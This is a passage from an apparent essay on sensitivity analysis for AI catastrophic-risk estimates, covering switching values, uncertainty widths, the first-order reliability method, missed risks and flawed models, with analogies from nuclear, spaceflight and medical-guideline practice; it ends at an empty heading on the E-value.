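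Correlation between inputs can make the switching value wrong even when the analyst uses means. Suppose more actors would try to use an AI model that gives more uplift, and the logarithms of the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. Each input keeps its old mean and median, so a calculation with fixed means still gives a switching value of 0.024 for the safeguards. But high values now tend to occur together, which raises the mean risk to 3 in 1,000 and lowers the correct switching value to 0.014. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyberattack model leaves out correlation between the stages of an attack. If the uncertain success rates of several stages rise and fall together, multiplying their averages will underestimate the expected harm.

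### The switching value of the uncertainty itself

The width of the uncertainty is an input like any other, and it has a switching value. With the median risk held at 2 in 10,000, the mean reaches the line when e^(σ²/2) equals the margin ratio m. Solving for σ gives

σ* = √(2 ln m).

For m = 5, σ* is 1.79, which means the 90% range extends a factor of about 19 on each side of the median. The example's range extends a factor of 30, so its mean is over the line. If a developer claimed a factor of 15 with the same median, the mean would be under the line. A reviewer could ask whether the developer knows the risk to within a factor of 19. That may be easier to answer than whether the mean is above 1 in 1,000.

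Better evidence about a single input can lower the mean to the tolerance line, even if that input's median stays the same. For uplift, the developer would have to narrow the range from a factor of 10 each way to about 4.7. For the safeguards, the range would have to narrow from a factor of 7.2 to 2.7. No amount of evidence about the number of actors or their chance of trying would lower the mean to the line unless it also lowered the medians, because uncertainty in the other inputs would keep the mean above it.

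Nuclear engineers have had to widen an uncertainty range by about this much. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, gave median estimates with uncertainty factors. After considering what the study had left out, Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in their paper *WASH-1400*, raised the uncertainty factor for its probabilities of early deaths from 5 to 20. If those factors mark a 90% range of a lognormal distribution, the mean rises from 1.6 to 5.2 times the median. A plant with a margin ratio of 5 on the median would have met a limit on the mean before the correction but not after it.

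That calculation leaves the median unchanged, but a fuller review may move it. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, Science Applications, Inc. compared two sets of criticisms of WASH-1400 and judged that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13 and that its mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. So a reviewer who finds that a developer was overconfident can't conclude from this alone that the risk is higher than the developer thought.

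The width of the uncertainty may matter more as AI improves. In the nine cyberattack models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the spread of the total risk almost always grew as the assumed AI became more capable. If that holds elsewhere, an AI model's mean risk estimate could cross a tolerance line even though the median had barely changed. All four inputs to the cyberattack models contributed similarly to the spread, so better evidence about any one might not narrow it enough.

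### Median, mean or 95th percentile

A tolerance line is incomplete until somebody decides which statistic to compare with it. The invented example gives a different result for each.

| Statistic | Risk in the example | Result | Switching value for the safeguards | 90% range at which the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2 in 1,000 | passes | 0.10 | none |
| Mean | 1.7 in 1,000 | fails | 0.024 | wider than a factor of 19 |
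| 95th percentile | 6.0 in 1,000 | fails | 0.006 | wider than a factor of 5 |

The median's one practical advantage is that it hardly depends on the extreme values, which nobody can estimate well. But it ignores how wide the uncertainty is. A developer who knows the risk to within a factor of 2 would get the same verdict as one with the same median who knows it only to within a factor of 100, so neither gains anything by finding out more.

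Medians also can't be added. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, found that reactor analysts customarily reported medians, and showed that adding them across accident types or reactors gives a wrong total, and a badly wrong one when the uncertainties are large. Suppose ten developers each released a model like the invented one. The medians would sum to 2 in 1,000 a year, but the expected number of catastrophes would be 17 in 1,000 a year. Means can always be added, even when the risks are correlated.

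Some recent AI proposals use the mean. *CENTRY* (2026), which sets out a method for monitoring AI risk continually, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and Anterola and colleagues also base their proposal on expected harm. The mean's weakness is that it depends on rare combinations of inputs. In the invented example, two thirds of the mean comes from the worst 5% of cases, where the evidence is thinnest. Estimating the mean by simulation adds sampling error. With 1,000 random draws, the standard error would be about 27%, and with 10,000 it would still be about 8%.

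A percentile rule limits how bad the risk may plausibly be. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) borrows the idea from finance. In its example of losses from poisoned training data and a biased ranking algorithm, the expected loss is $55,884 a year and the 90th percentile is $87,879. A company with a limit of $60,000 would be within it on the expected loss but over it on the 90th percentile. With a 95th percentile rule, the switching value of the width is the margin ratio. If the median is a fifth of the tolerance line, the top of the 90% range must be no more than five times the median.

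A 95th percentile rule still takes no account of how bad the worst 5% of cases are. It is usually stricter than a rule based on the mean, but if a lognormal risk has a 90% range wider than a factor of about 220 each way from the median, the mean is above the 95th percentile. A model could then pass the 95th percentile rule but fail one based on the mean.

The mean seems the best basis for a tolerance line, because it penalises ignorance and allows risks from different sources to be added. Nuclear regulators reached a similar view. In 1980, the advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed limits on expected values, partly because these reflect some of the uncertainty, according to the NRC's history of its safety goals. The NRC (1999) says the goals then in force allowed for uncertainty implicitly by referring to the mean.

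The tolerance line has to suit the statistic it is compared with, though. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, proposed limits for use with mean values and said that higher limits would be appropriate for more conservative estimates. In the invented example, the 95th percentile is about 3.5 times the mean, so a limit of 3.5 in 1,000 on the 95th percentile would be as strict as a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the mean. That ratio would change if the range of uncertainty were narrower or wider.

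## Several errors at once, and risks the model omits

Each switching value so far has concerned an error in a single input. If several inputs are each slightly too low, the true risk can reach the tolerance line without any of them coming near its own switching value. With a margin ratio of 5, a single input must be five times too low to bring the risk up to the line. Two inputs that are each 2.24 times too low have the same effect, since 2.24 × 2.24 is about 5, and so do four inputs that are each about 1.5 times too low. In general, if n inputs are multiplied together and the margin ratio is m, the risk reaches the line when each input is too low by a factor of m^(1/n).

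The more inputs a model has, the smaller this factor gets. In a model that multiplied ten uncertain inputs, the risk would cross the tolerance line if each true value were 17% above its estimate.

Independent errors rarely all go in the same direction. With the lognormal ranges given earlier for the invented example, there is less than a 1% chance that all four inputs are at least 1.5 times too low. But unequal errors can also bring the estimate to the line. For example, the number of actors could be exactly right while the safeguards fail twice as often as expected and the uplift is two and a half times too low. A reviewer needs to know the total probability of all the combinations that reach the line, and which one is most likely.

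### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers face the same problem, because a beam can collapse under an ordinary load if it is weaker than usual. One of their standard tools for this problem is the first-order reliability method (FORM).

The engineer first writes a function that is positive when the structure holds and negative when it fails, such as strength minus load. Engineers call the boundary where the function equals zero the limit state. For an AI risk estimate, the function is the tolerance line minus the true risk, so "failure" means that the true risk is over the line, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens.

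Next, the engineer puts all the inputs on one scale by counting how many standard deviations each value lies from the centre of its range. For a lognormal input x with log standard deviation σ, this number is

u = (ln x − ln median) ÷ σ.

The invented safeguards have a median failure rate of 0.02 and a log standard deviation of 1.2, so a failure rate of 0.066 is one standard deviation above the median on the log scale. For independent inputs with other distributions, the equivalent number of standard deviations is the point on a standard bell curve with the same percentile as the input's value (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024, *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*).

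On this scale the central estimate is at zero, and combinations of inputs become less probable with distance from it, equally in every direction. The most probable combination on the boundary is therefore the one nearest zero. Engineers call it the design point, and its distance from zero is the reliability index, β. Finally, they replace the real boundary with a flat surface that touches it at the design point. The probability of lying beyond that surface is Φ(−β), the area under a standard bell curve more than β standard deviations below the mean. "First-order" refers to this flat approximation.

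Hasofer and Lind introduced this index in 1974. According to Broccardo and Royset's *Beyond the Design Point*, earlier indices could change when an engineer rewrote the same limit state in an equivalent form.

Two of the invented inputs, the safeguards' failure rate and uplift, can be plotted against each other in standard deviations, with the other two inputs held at their medians. The tolerance line is then a straight line that crosses the axes at 1.34 and 1.15, the distances to the two single switching values. The shortest path from the centre to the line is diagonal, with both inputs wrong at once, and is only 0.87 long. A combination of errors can therefore be much more likely than any one error large enough to reach the line alone.

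### The formula for a product

When a risk model is a product of independent lognormal inputs, the index has a simple formula. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

ln R = ln R₀ + σ₁u₁ + σ₂u₂ + … + σₙuₙ,

where R₀ is the risk with every input at its median. The risk reaches the tolerance line T when

σ₁u₁ + σ₂u₂ + … + σₙuₙ = ln T − ln R₀ = ln m.

This is the equation of a flat surface, and ordinary geometry gives its distance from the centre:

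β = ln m ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²).

Engineers use nearly the same formula when a structure's load and strength are both lognormal. Duke University's course notes *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) define the reliability index as the mean logarithm of strength minus the mean logarithm of load, divided by the square root of the sum of the two log variances. Here the estimated risk replaces the load, and the tolerance line, which is known exactly, replaces the strength.

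In the invented example, ln 5 is 1.61 and the square root of the summed variances is 2.07, so their ratio, β, is 0.78. The chance that the true risk is over the line is Φ(−0.78), or 22%.

| Input | Distance to its own switching value (standard deviations) | Chance that it lies beyond that value | Value at the design point | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors per year | 3.2 | 0.06% | 22 | 1.10 |
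| Chance that each tries | 2.0 | 2% | 0.127 | 1.27 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 1.3 | 9% | 0.034 | 1.72 |
| Uplift | 1.1 | 13% | 0.0104 | 2.09 |
| All four together | 0.78 | 22% | risk of 0.001 | 5 |

The 22% matches the earlier result that the true risk has a 78% chance of being under the line. They match because the boundary is already flat in this example, which makes the approximation exact.

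Several errors at once could make the estimate wrong, even though each input in the first four rows is probably on the safe side of its switching value. A reviewer who checked those rows one at a time might be wrongly reassured. At the design point, the most likely such combination of errors, there would be 22 capable actors instead of 20, nearly 13% of them would try, 3.4% of attempts would get past the safeguards, and the uplift would be about double its estimated value. None of these figures would surprise an expert who had given the ranges in the example.

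Most of the movement comes from the inputs people know least about. When inputs are multiplied together, each input's share of the distance, measured in logarithms, equals its share of the total log variance. Uplift accounts for 46%, the safeguards for 34%, the chance of trying for 15% and the number of actors for 6%. These shares are the squares of what engineers call α-factors.

FORM gives a reviewer more to check than a simulation does, although a simulation gives the 22% directly. Der Kiureghian (2024), in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*, argues that simulation can estimate a probability to any desired accuracy, given enough computing, but that its main product is the probability alone. FORM also yields the most likely combination of values at which the structure fails and the relative importance of each input. A reviewer can ask an expert on safeguards or biology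 whether that combination is believable, which is much easier than asking anyone whether 22% is believable.

The formula also gives the margin ratio needed for any chosen level of confidence. In Duke University's notes, an index of 1.28 corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 10, and an index of 2.33 to 1 in 100. With the widths in the example, a developer would need a margin ratio of about 14 to limit the chance of being over the line to 10%, and about 124 to limit it to 1%.

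For a bridge, these probabilities describe real variation in loads from day to day and in strength from one beam to the next. But the invented developer's safeguards have one true failure rate, which nobody knows, so the 22% measures the reviewer's doubt, and it is only a guess if the ranges behind it were guesses.

### How far over the line

A reliability index measures how likely the risk is to be over the line, but not how far over it might be. This is why the example can have a 78% chance of passing and still fail on the mean. Broccardo and Royset make the same criticism of the index when it is applied to structures. They compare two loads, one with a heavier tail, adjusted so that a structure has the same probability of failing under either, about 2.5 in 10,000. The index is then identical, even though failures under one load may be much more severe.

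They propose reporting a second point, the mean failure point, which represents a typical case beyond the boundary. In the invented example, their formula for flat boundaries puts it 1.35 standard deviations from the centre. At that point, there would be 24 capable actors, 15% of them would try, 5% of attempts would get past the safeguards, and the uplift would be 0.018, giving a risk of 3.3 in 1,000, more than three times the tolerance line.

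### Curved boundaries and several design points

Real risk models usually add up several routes to harm, which makes the boundary curved. The earlier version of the example had a second route, a 0.06 chance that a group steals the model. Suppose that 0.06 is a median too, with a log standard deviation of 1.0. The nearest point on the boundary is now 0.42 standard deviations away, and FORM gives a 34% chance of being over the line. Integrating numerically over all five inputs gives 41%.

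The first-order reliability method (FORM) underestimates the chance that the risk is over the line because it treats the boundary as flat. Either route can take the risk over the line without the other, so the boundary curves around the inputs' central values, and a flat surface misses some combinations that are over the line. AI risk researchers build models that add up products of lognormal inputs, and for these FORM always errs in this direction when the central estimate is under the line.

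Der Kiureghian notes that no measure of FORM's error is available. The method tends to be more accurate for small probabilities, and the probabilities here are large. It can also become less accurate as the number of inputs grows, because the design point, the most probable single combination, may account for only a small part of the total probability. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) describes FORM as suited to problems with few inputs and a boundary that is at most moderately curved. For a model with dozens of inputs, it would be safer to take the probability from a simulation and use FORM only to find the design point.

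A boundary can also have more than one design point. Papaioannou and Straub work through a curved boundary with two, one 2.91 standard deviations from the centre and the other 3.09 away in a very different direction. A simulation with 100 million draws puts the failure probability at 3.02 in 1,000. FORM gives 2.82 in 1,000 if the analyst uses both points, but 1.8 in 1,000, which is 40% too low, if the analyst finds only the nearer one. Computer searches for the design point start from one place and move step by step, so they can easily stop at the first one they reach. Some never converge, and TUM's *First-Order Reliability Method*, a page for the Munich university's software, warns that its own search algorithm may not.

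For an AI model, two design points might represent two different ways the estimate could be wrong. The safeguards could be weak, or thieves could copy the model, which would make the safeguards irrelevant. If weak safeguards were the likelier problem, a reviewer who heard only about them could spend the whole review on safeguards and overlook theft.

### Wrong distributions and linked inputs

The shape of each input's distribution can matter more than any of this. In another of Papaioannou and Straub's examples, a bar props up a beam. When the load and the strengths of the beam and bar all follow bell curves, the failure probability is 7.8 in 1,000. When the two strengths are lognormal instead, with the same means and standard deviations, it is 0.22 in 1,000, or 35 times lower. The most influential input also changes, from the beam's strength to the load. An engineer can test many beams to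 find out which shape is right, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI uplift.

The chance of being over the line also depends on the widths of the input distributions. In the invented example, if the experts were overconfident and every log standard deviation should be twice as large, that chance would rise from 22% to 35%. If every one should be half as large, it would fall to 6%.

The simple formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. If the logarithms of two inputs are correlated, the sum under the square root gains a term, 2ρσᵢσⱼ, where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair would raise the example's 22% to 30%. The effect is proportionally greater for developers who appear to have a large margin. With a margin ratio of 124, the same correlation would raise a 1% chance of being over the line to 6%.

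Inputs can be linked in the real world, as when more people try to use a model because it gives more uplift. Errors in the inputs can also be linked because the same people supplied the estimates. For the cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a single expert checked the starting values for each scenario. If that expert generally underrated attackers, several inputs would be too low at once.

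Analysts have ways to handle correlation. *FORM*, a page in the manual for the statistics program OpenTURNS, names two transformations that turn linked inputs into a standard form before the search begins. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, functions that describe how variables move together. With all these techniques, analysts still have to estimate how strong the links are.

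### Pathways outside the model

So far, every error has been inside the model. The invented estimate is 2 in 10,000 a year and the tolerance line is 10 in 10,000, so a pathway the developer left out would have to add 8 in 10,000 to reach the line, four times the risk from everything in the model. The switching value for completeness is therefore one fifth, because the true risk does not exceed the line as long as the model captures at least that share of it.

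Murray and colleagues say that not every scenario needs modelling, and they deliberately keep only the most relevant. This is reasonable for finding where AI helps attackers most, but comparing the total with a tolerance line treats every omitted scenario as having zero risk.

Other gaps are discovered only after something goes wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet, although the AI models being tested were told they had no internet access. The company said its pre-release testing had not anticipated the resulting incidents and that its tests probably still had other gaps.

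Nobody can measure an unknown risk in advance, but analysts in older industries can look back and see how much they missed. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to do this for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. For the Space Shuttle, they started from a NASA risk model built after both fatal accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, which other researchers had used to work out how dangerous each past flight had been. Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk using the low probabilities that analysts would have assigned to the causes of the accidents, booster failure and debris strikes, if neither accident had happened. The ratio between the two results shows how much a careful analysis would have missed at the time.

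| System | True risk ÷ risk from causes understood at the time |
|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, just before the Challenger accident | about 5 |
| Space Shuttle, before its 87th flight | about 3 |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets, early launches | about 10 |
| Atlas rocket, early launches | about 3 |
| Delta rocket, early launches | about 1 |
| Nuclear reactors, compared with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study | 4 to 10 |

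A margin ratio of 5 would have been just enough for the Shuttle before Challenger but far too small for the early Soyuz. Delta did well because its designers started with an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

These ratios are rough. The rocket figures come from failure records because most of those programmes never had a formal risk analysis to compare with. The reactor figure rests on three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, so few that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to about 10. Two of the three accidents also happened outside the United States, while the study was about American reactors. The Shuttle is memorable partly because it had two disasters, so a set of systems chosen at random might give lower ratios.

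Still, engineers knew before Challenger that the booster seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues blame poor checks on the models and overconfidence after earlier successes. A reviewer who looks only for risks missing from a model could therefore overlook the greater danger, which may be a risk that the model includes but greatly underestimates.

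A longer version of the paper lists conditions that tend to make missed risks larger, including new technology, designs that go beyond past experience, complicated interactions between parts, and pressure to meet schedules. Several of these apply to companies racing to release new AI models. In rocketry, the total risk typically halved after about 40 launches because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared, but that method can't prevent a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

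In 2014, NASA's outside safety panel urged the agency to keep "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk of its new rocket and capsule and the worst risk it would accept. Benjamin and colleagues point out that NASA already required reserves for cost, schedule and weight, but not for the probability of losing a crew. Their approach requires the known risks plus an allowance for the missed ones to fit under the limit. If the true risk is K times the calculated risk, the margin ratio has to be at least K. The invented developer would pass if K were 3, reach the limit exactly if it were 5, and reach twice the limit if it were 10.

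### The chance that the model is wrong

A model can also be wrong in ways that no added pathway or wider range would repair. The developer may have misunderstood how the catastrophe would come about, or made a mistake in a spreadsheet. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is only the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

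P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a disaster X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The reader's overall probability of disaster should then be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the report's estimate would barely change it.

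The formula can be solved for a switching value. Let B be the true risk if the model is flawed. The overall risk reaches the tolerance line when the chance of a flaw is

p* = (T − R) ÷ (B − R).

For the invented developer, a true risk of 1 in 100 in the event of a flaw gives 0.0008 ÷ 0.0098, or about 8%.

| True risk if the model is flawed | Chance of a flaw at which the overall risk reaches the line |
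|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.8% |

A lower risk estimate hardly changes these figures. If the developer improved the safeguards until the modelled risk was zero, the 8% would rise only to 10%. Once the estimate is far enough below the tolerance line, a developer gains more by checking the model than by lowering the estimate further.

Ord and colleagues collected the evidence they could find on how often serious arguments are flawed. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time when they give drugs. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from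 *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88% of them.

Few of these errors would change a risk estimate much, and none of the rates comes from AI. But an 8% chance of a serious flaw is plausible for a model in a young field with little past data to test it against.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The predicted yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model. The bomb's designers understood the physics but neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and it exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. Standard sensitivity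 analysis would have caught neither mistake, because it varies the numbers inside a model but not the model's structure.

Their main case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance that it would create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out and repaired the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower, under 1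 in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues in effect calculated a switching value for the larger collider at CERN. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for confidence that it was that low, and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

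### Whether doubt should always raise the estimate

One objection is that a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that almost any alternative to an extremely low estimate is higher. This is convincing at one in a billion but weaker at 2 in 10,000, because the invented model could easily have a flaw that makes the true risk zero, such as missing a further step that the catastrophe needs and no attacker could manage. The mean in the 1975 reactor study, for instance, was probably too high. So B should be an average over every way the model could be wrong, including the harmless ones. If half of all flaws meant no risk and half meant a risk of 1 in 50, B would be the 1 in 100 used above.

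Another objection is that, by this argument, no action would be permissible, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. A developer whose model might help someone cause a catastrophe can't use this defence, because a plausible mechanism is the reason for the risk estimate.

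The harder problem is that B is a guess. A reviewer can fail nearly any developer by choosing 1 in 10, or pass nearly any by choosing 1 in 1,000. The calculation is useful mainly for exposing that choice. It should not be combined with an allowance like NASA's, because the ratio between true and calculated risk in past accidents already includes the effect of flawed models, so using both would count the same doubt twice.

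Since nobody can remove the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose the invented developer's model has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the true risk is 1 in 100 if it is. The overall risk is then about 2.2 in 1,000, which is above the tolerance line. If a second team using different methods reached the same estimate, and its model also had a 20% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 4% and the overall risk would drop to about 0.6 in 1,000. This calculation holds only if the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. A second estimate would provide much less reassurance if both teams asked the same experts or started from the same list of attack scenarios.

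Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a model on smaller, more common harms that can be observed. Murray and colleagues apply the same idea to cyberattacks. They say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly loss figures show no change, its builders should find out why. A model of an unprecedented catastrophe can't be checked this way unless it also predicts smaller incidents that people can count.

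## How much bias in the evidence would change a health recommendation

The inputs to a risk model come from trials, surveys and incident records, any of which can be biased. Medical statisticians calculate switching values for the studies themselves. They call these bias-adjustment thresholds and use them to check guidelines on which treatment doctors should prefer.

Many guidelines rely on network meta-analysis, which combines trials that each compare only some of the available treatments. If some trials compare treatment A with B and others compare B with C, an analyst can estimate how A compares with C and rank all three, even if nobody has tested A against C.

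### The smallest correction that matters

Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, worked out how large the bias in each comparison in a network would have to be to change the recommended treatment, and which treatment would replace it. They did this by trial and error, altering one result in small steps and rerunning the whole analysis until a different treatment came top.

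Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, replaced the reruns with algebra. For each rival to the best treatment,

correction needed = lead over the rival ÷ change in the lead per unit of correction.

The analyst calculates this for every rival. The smallest positive answer and the negative answer closest to zero are the study's two thresholds, and the rival that produced each one becomes the recommendation once the correction passes that threshold. In one of Caldwell and colleagues' examples, low-fat diets led low-carbohydrate diets by only 0.39 kg of weight loss. A 0.9 kg reduction in the result of the trials that compared the two directly was enough to reverse the order, so each kilogram of correction must have reduced the lead by a little under half a kilogram. The lead fell by less than the correction because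 the rest of the network also supplied evidence on that comparison.

Adding the two thresholds to a study's result gives the invariant interval, the range within which the result could lie without changing the recommendation. Sometimes the interval has no limit on one side, because no correction in that direction would change the recommendation. If the study's 95% confidence interval extends beyond the invariant interval, chance alone could have produced the wrong recommendation. A confidence interval that lies within the invariant interval is only partly reassuring, because a large trial can be both precise and biased.

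### Social anxiety

Phillippo and colleagues applied the method to the evidence behind a social anxiety guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. The network covered 41 treatments and 100 studies. Trials had directly compared 84 of the 820 possible pairs of treatments.

Group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine came top. According to Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, it reduced symptoms by 1.68 standard deviations compared with placebo. (This ranking considers only how well treatments work. NICE's actual recommendations also took account of cost.)

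The recommendation is most sensitive to the estimate that this combination outperforms one of the other treatments by 0.88 standard deviations. If that estimate were too high by 0.46 or more, making the true advantage 0.42 or less, cognitive therapy would rank first instead. A larger advantage would never change the recommendation, so the invariant interval runs from 0.42 to infinity.

Only five of the 84 comparisons had a threshold below 0.8 standard deviations, and in all five the new recommendation would be cognitive therapy, which already ranked second. Phillippo and colleagues judged that the other 79 would need unrealistically large corrections to change the recommendation. A panel could therefore concentrate on those five comparisons, even if some of the other trials were poor. The 0.8 cut-off is questionable, however, because behavioural scientists call a treatment effect of that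 size large only by convention, and this doesn't show that bias in therapy trials is always smaller.

A small threshold can also be harmless, because a decision that changes easily may make little difference to patients. In a network of clot-dissolving treatments, Phillippo and colleagues found one study whose result had to change by only 0.01, on a logarithmic scale of the odds of death, to produce a new recommendation. Three of the treatments were almost tied, however, and the researchers thought a panel would probably recommend any of the three.

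### The direction of a bias, and biases that trials share

The likely direction of a bias matters as well as its size. For a NICE guideline on preventing headaches, Phillippo and colleagues recommended any drug that prevented at least half a headache day a month compared with placebo and came within half a day of the best drug. The best, propranolol, prevented 1.19 days, so the cutoff was 0.69. *Confidence in recommendations based on Network Meta-Analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2018) lists a related option, propranolol or nadolol, at 0.60 days. An upward correction of 0.09 days, or about two hours a month, would have added it to the recommended drugs.

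Bias was unlikely to change this part of the recommendation, even though it looks fragile, but chance still could. Bias in drug trials usually makes a drug look better than it is, so correcting for it would lower the 0.60 and move the drug further from qualifying.

Several trials may also share a bias. Patients know whether they are having therapy, for example, so every trial of therapy against an inactive control may exaggerate its benefits. The effects on the treatment's lead add up, so if two studies each have a threshold of 1.0 against the same rival, a bias of 0.5 in both is enough to change the recommendation.

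In the social anxiety network, the evidence would have to overestimate the effects of all psychological treatments by 1.54 standard deviations, or underestimate them by 0.66, before the recommendation changed. Phillippo and colleagues considered both figures implausible and pointed out that an overestimate of 1.54 would mean most of the therapies were harmful.

### The dispute with GRADE

Reviewers usually assess medical evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the evidence for each estimate as high, moderate, low or very low, considering flaws in the studies, imprecision, relevance to the question, disagreement between studies, and the possibility that some results were never published.

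Caldwell and colleagues object that a panel can't tell from these ratings whether a flaw affects its recommendation. They compared the two methods on 25 trials of branded weight-loss programmes. These included low-fat diets, low-carbohydrate diets, "balanced" diets with moderate amounts of each nutrient, and LEARN, a programme that combines diet with exercise and lifestyle changes. Low-fat diets ranked first.

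| Comparison | GRADE rating | Bias that would change the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| LEARN and no diet | low | none up to 5 kg |
| Balanced and LEARN | low | none up to 5 kg |
| Low-fat and LEARN | low | none up to 5 kg |
| Low-carbohydrate and LEARN | low | 4.5 kg |
| Low-carbohydrate and balanced | moderate | 1.0 kg |
| Low-fat and balanced | moderate | 0.9 kg |
| Low-fat and low-carbohydrate | moderate | 0.9 kg |
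| Each of the three diets and no diet | moderate | none up to 5 kg |

A panel that used the ratings to decide what to check would have started with the four comparisons rated low, but no plausible bias in any of them would have changed the recommendation. The three comparisons where plausible bias could have changed it all had the better rating.

Caldwell and colleagues' other example, drugs to prevent hip fractures, was less clear-cut. In six of the 16 comparisons, bias of up to 0.5 on the log odds scale could change the recommendation. Three of the six were rated low, two moderate and one high, which was the only high rating in the network. Across both examples, plausible bias could change the recommendation in 3 of 10 low-rated comparisons and 5 of 15 moderate ones. Two networks are too few to show how often this happens, and Caldwell and colleagues chose the cut-offs for plausible bias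 themselves.

The disagreement between the ratings and the thresholds is unsurprising, because a rating reflects how likely the evidence is to be wrong, while a threshold measures how wrong it would have to be to change the recommendation. The criticism is fair mainly because ratings are supposed to do more than this for guideline writers. GRADE's own handbook defines quality, for them, as whether confidence in an estimate is adequate to support a particular recommendation.

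Phillippo and colleagues add two practical complaints about the version of GRADE for networks. Reviewers may replace a network estimate with a better-rated direct or indirect one, so they can end up concluding that treatment A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The work also becomes unmanageable in a network as large as the one for social anxiety.

GRADE's developers have answered some of these criticisms. Later guidance lets reviewers skip rating the indirect evidence where the direct evidence is of high quality and contributes at least as much to the estimate. Another group of statisticians built a version that weights each rating by how much the evidence contributes to the estimate. Phillippo and colleagues accept that this version is rigorous, but reply that evidence can strongly affect an estimate without changing the decision.

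In 2017, the GRADE Working Group redefined certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range. Under this definition, reviewers can be highly certain that a drug does some good but much less certain that it does enough good to be worth taking. *GRADE Guidance* (Wiercioch, Morgano and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to set the thresholds between trivial, small, moderate and large effects. Analysts can calculate them from general coefficients and the value people place on the health outcome, or survey decision makers directly.

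These decision thresholds resemble tolerance lines because people choose them and then compare an estimate with them. They make GRADE ratings more relevant to decisions, but they don't show which trial would have to be wrong, or by how much, for the estimate to cross a threshold.

Threshold analysis has the opposite gap, because somebody still has to judge whether a bias of 0.9 kg is plausible. Phillippo and colleagues recommend using formal assessments of each study's flaws to do so. The two approaches therefore work better together, with thresholds used to find the influential studies and ratings used to help judge whether those studies could be wrong by enough to change the recommendation. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* nevertheless used threshold analysis instead of GRADE, and cited a NICE recommendation to use threshold analysis for complex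 networks.

### The E-value

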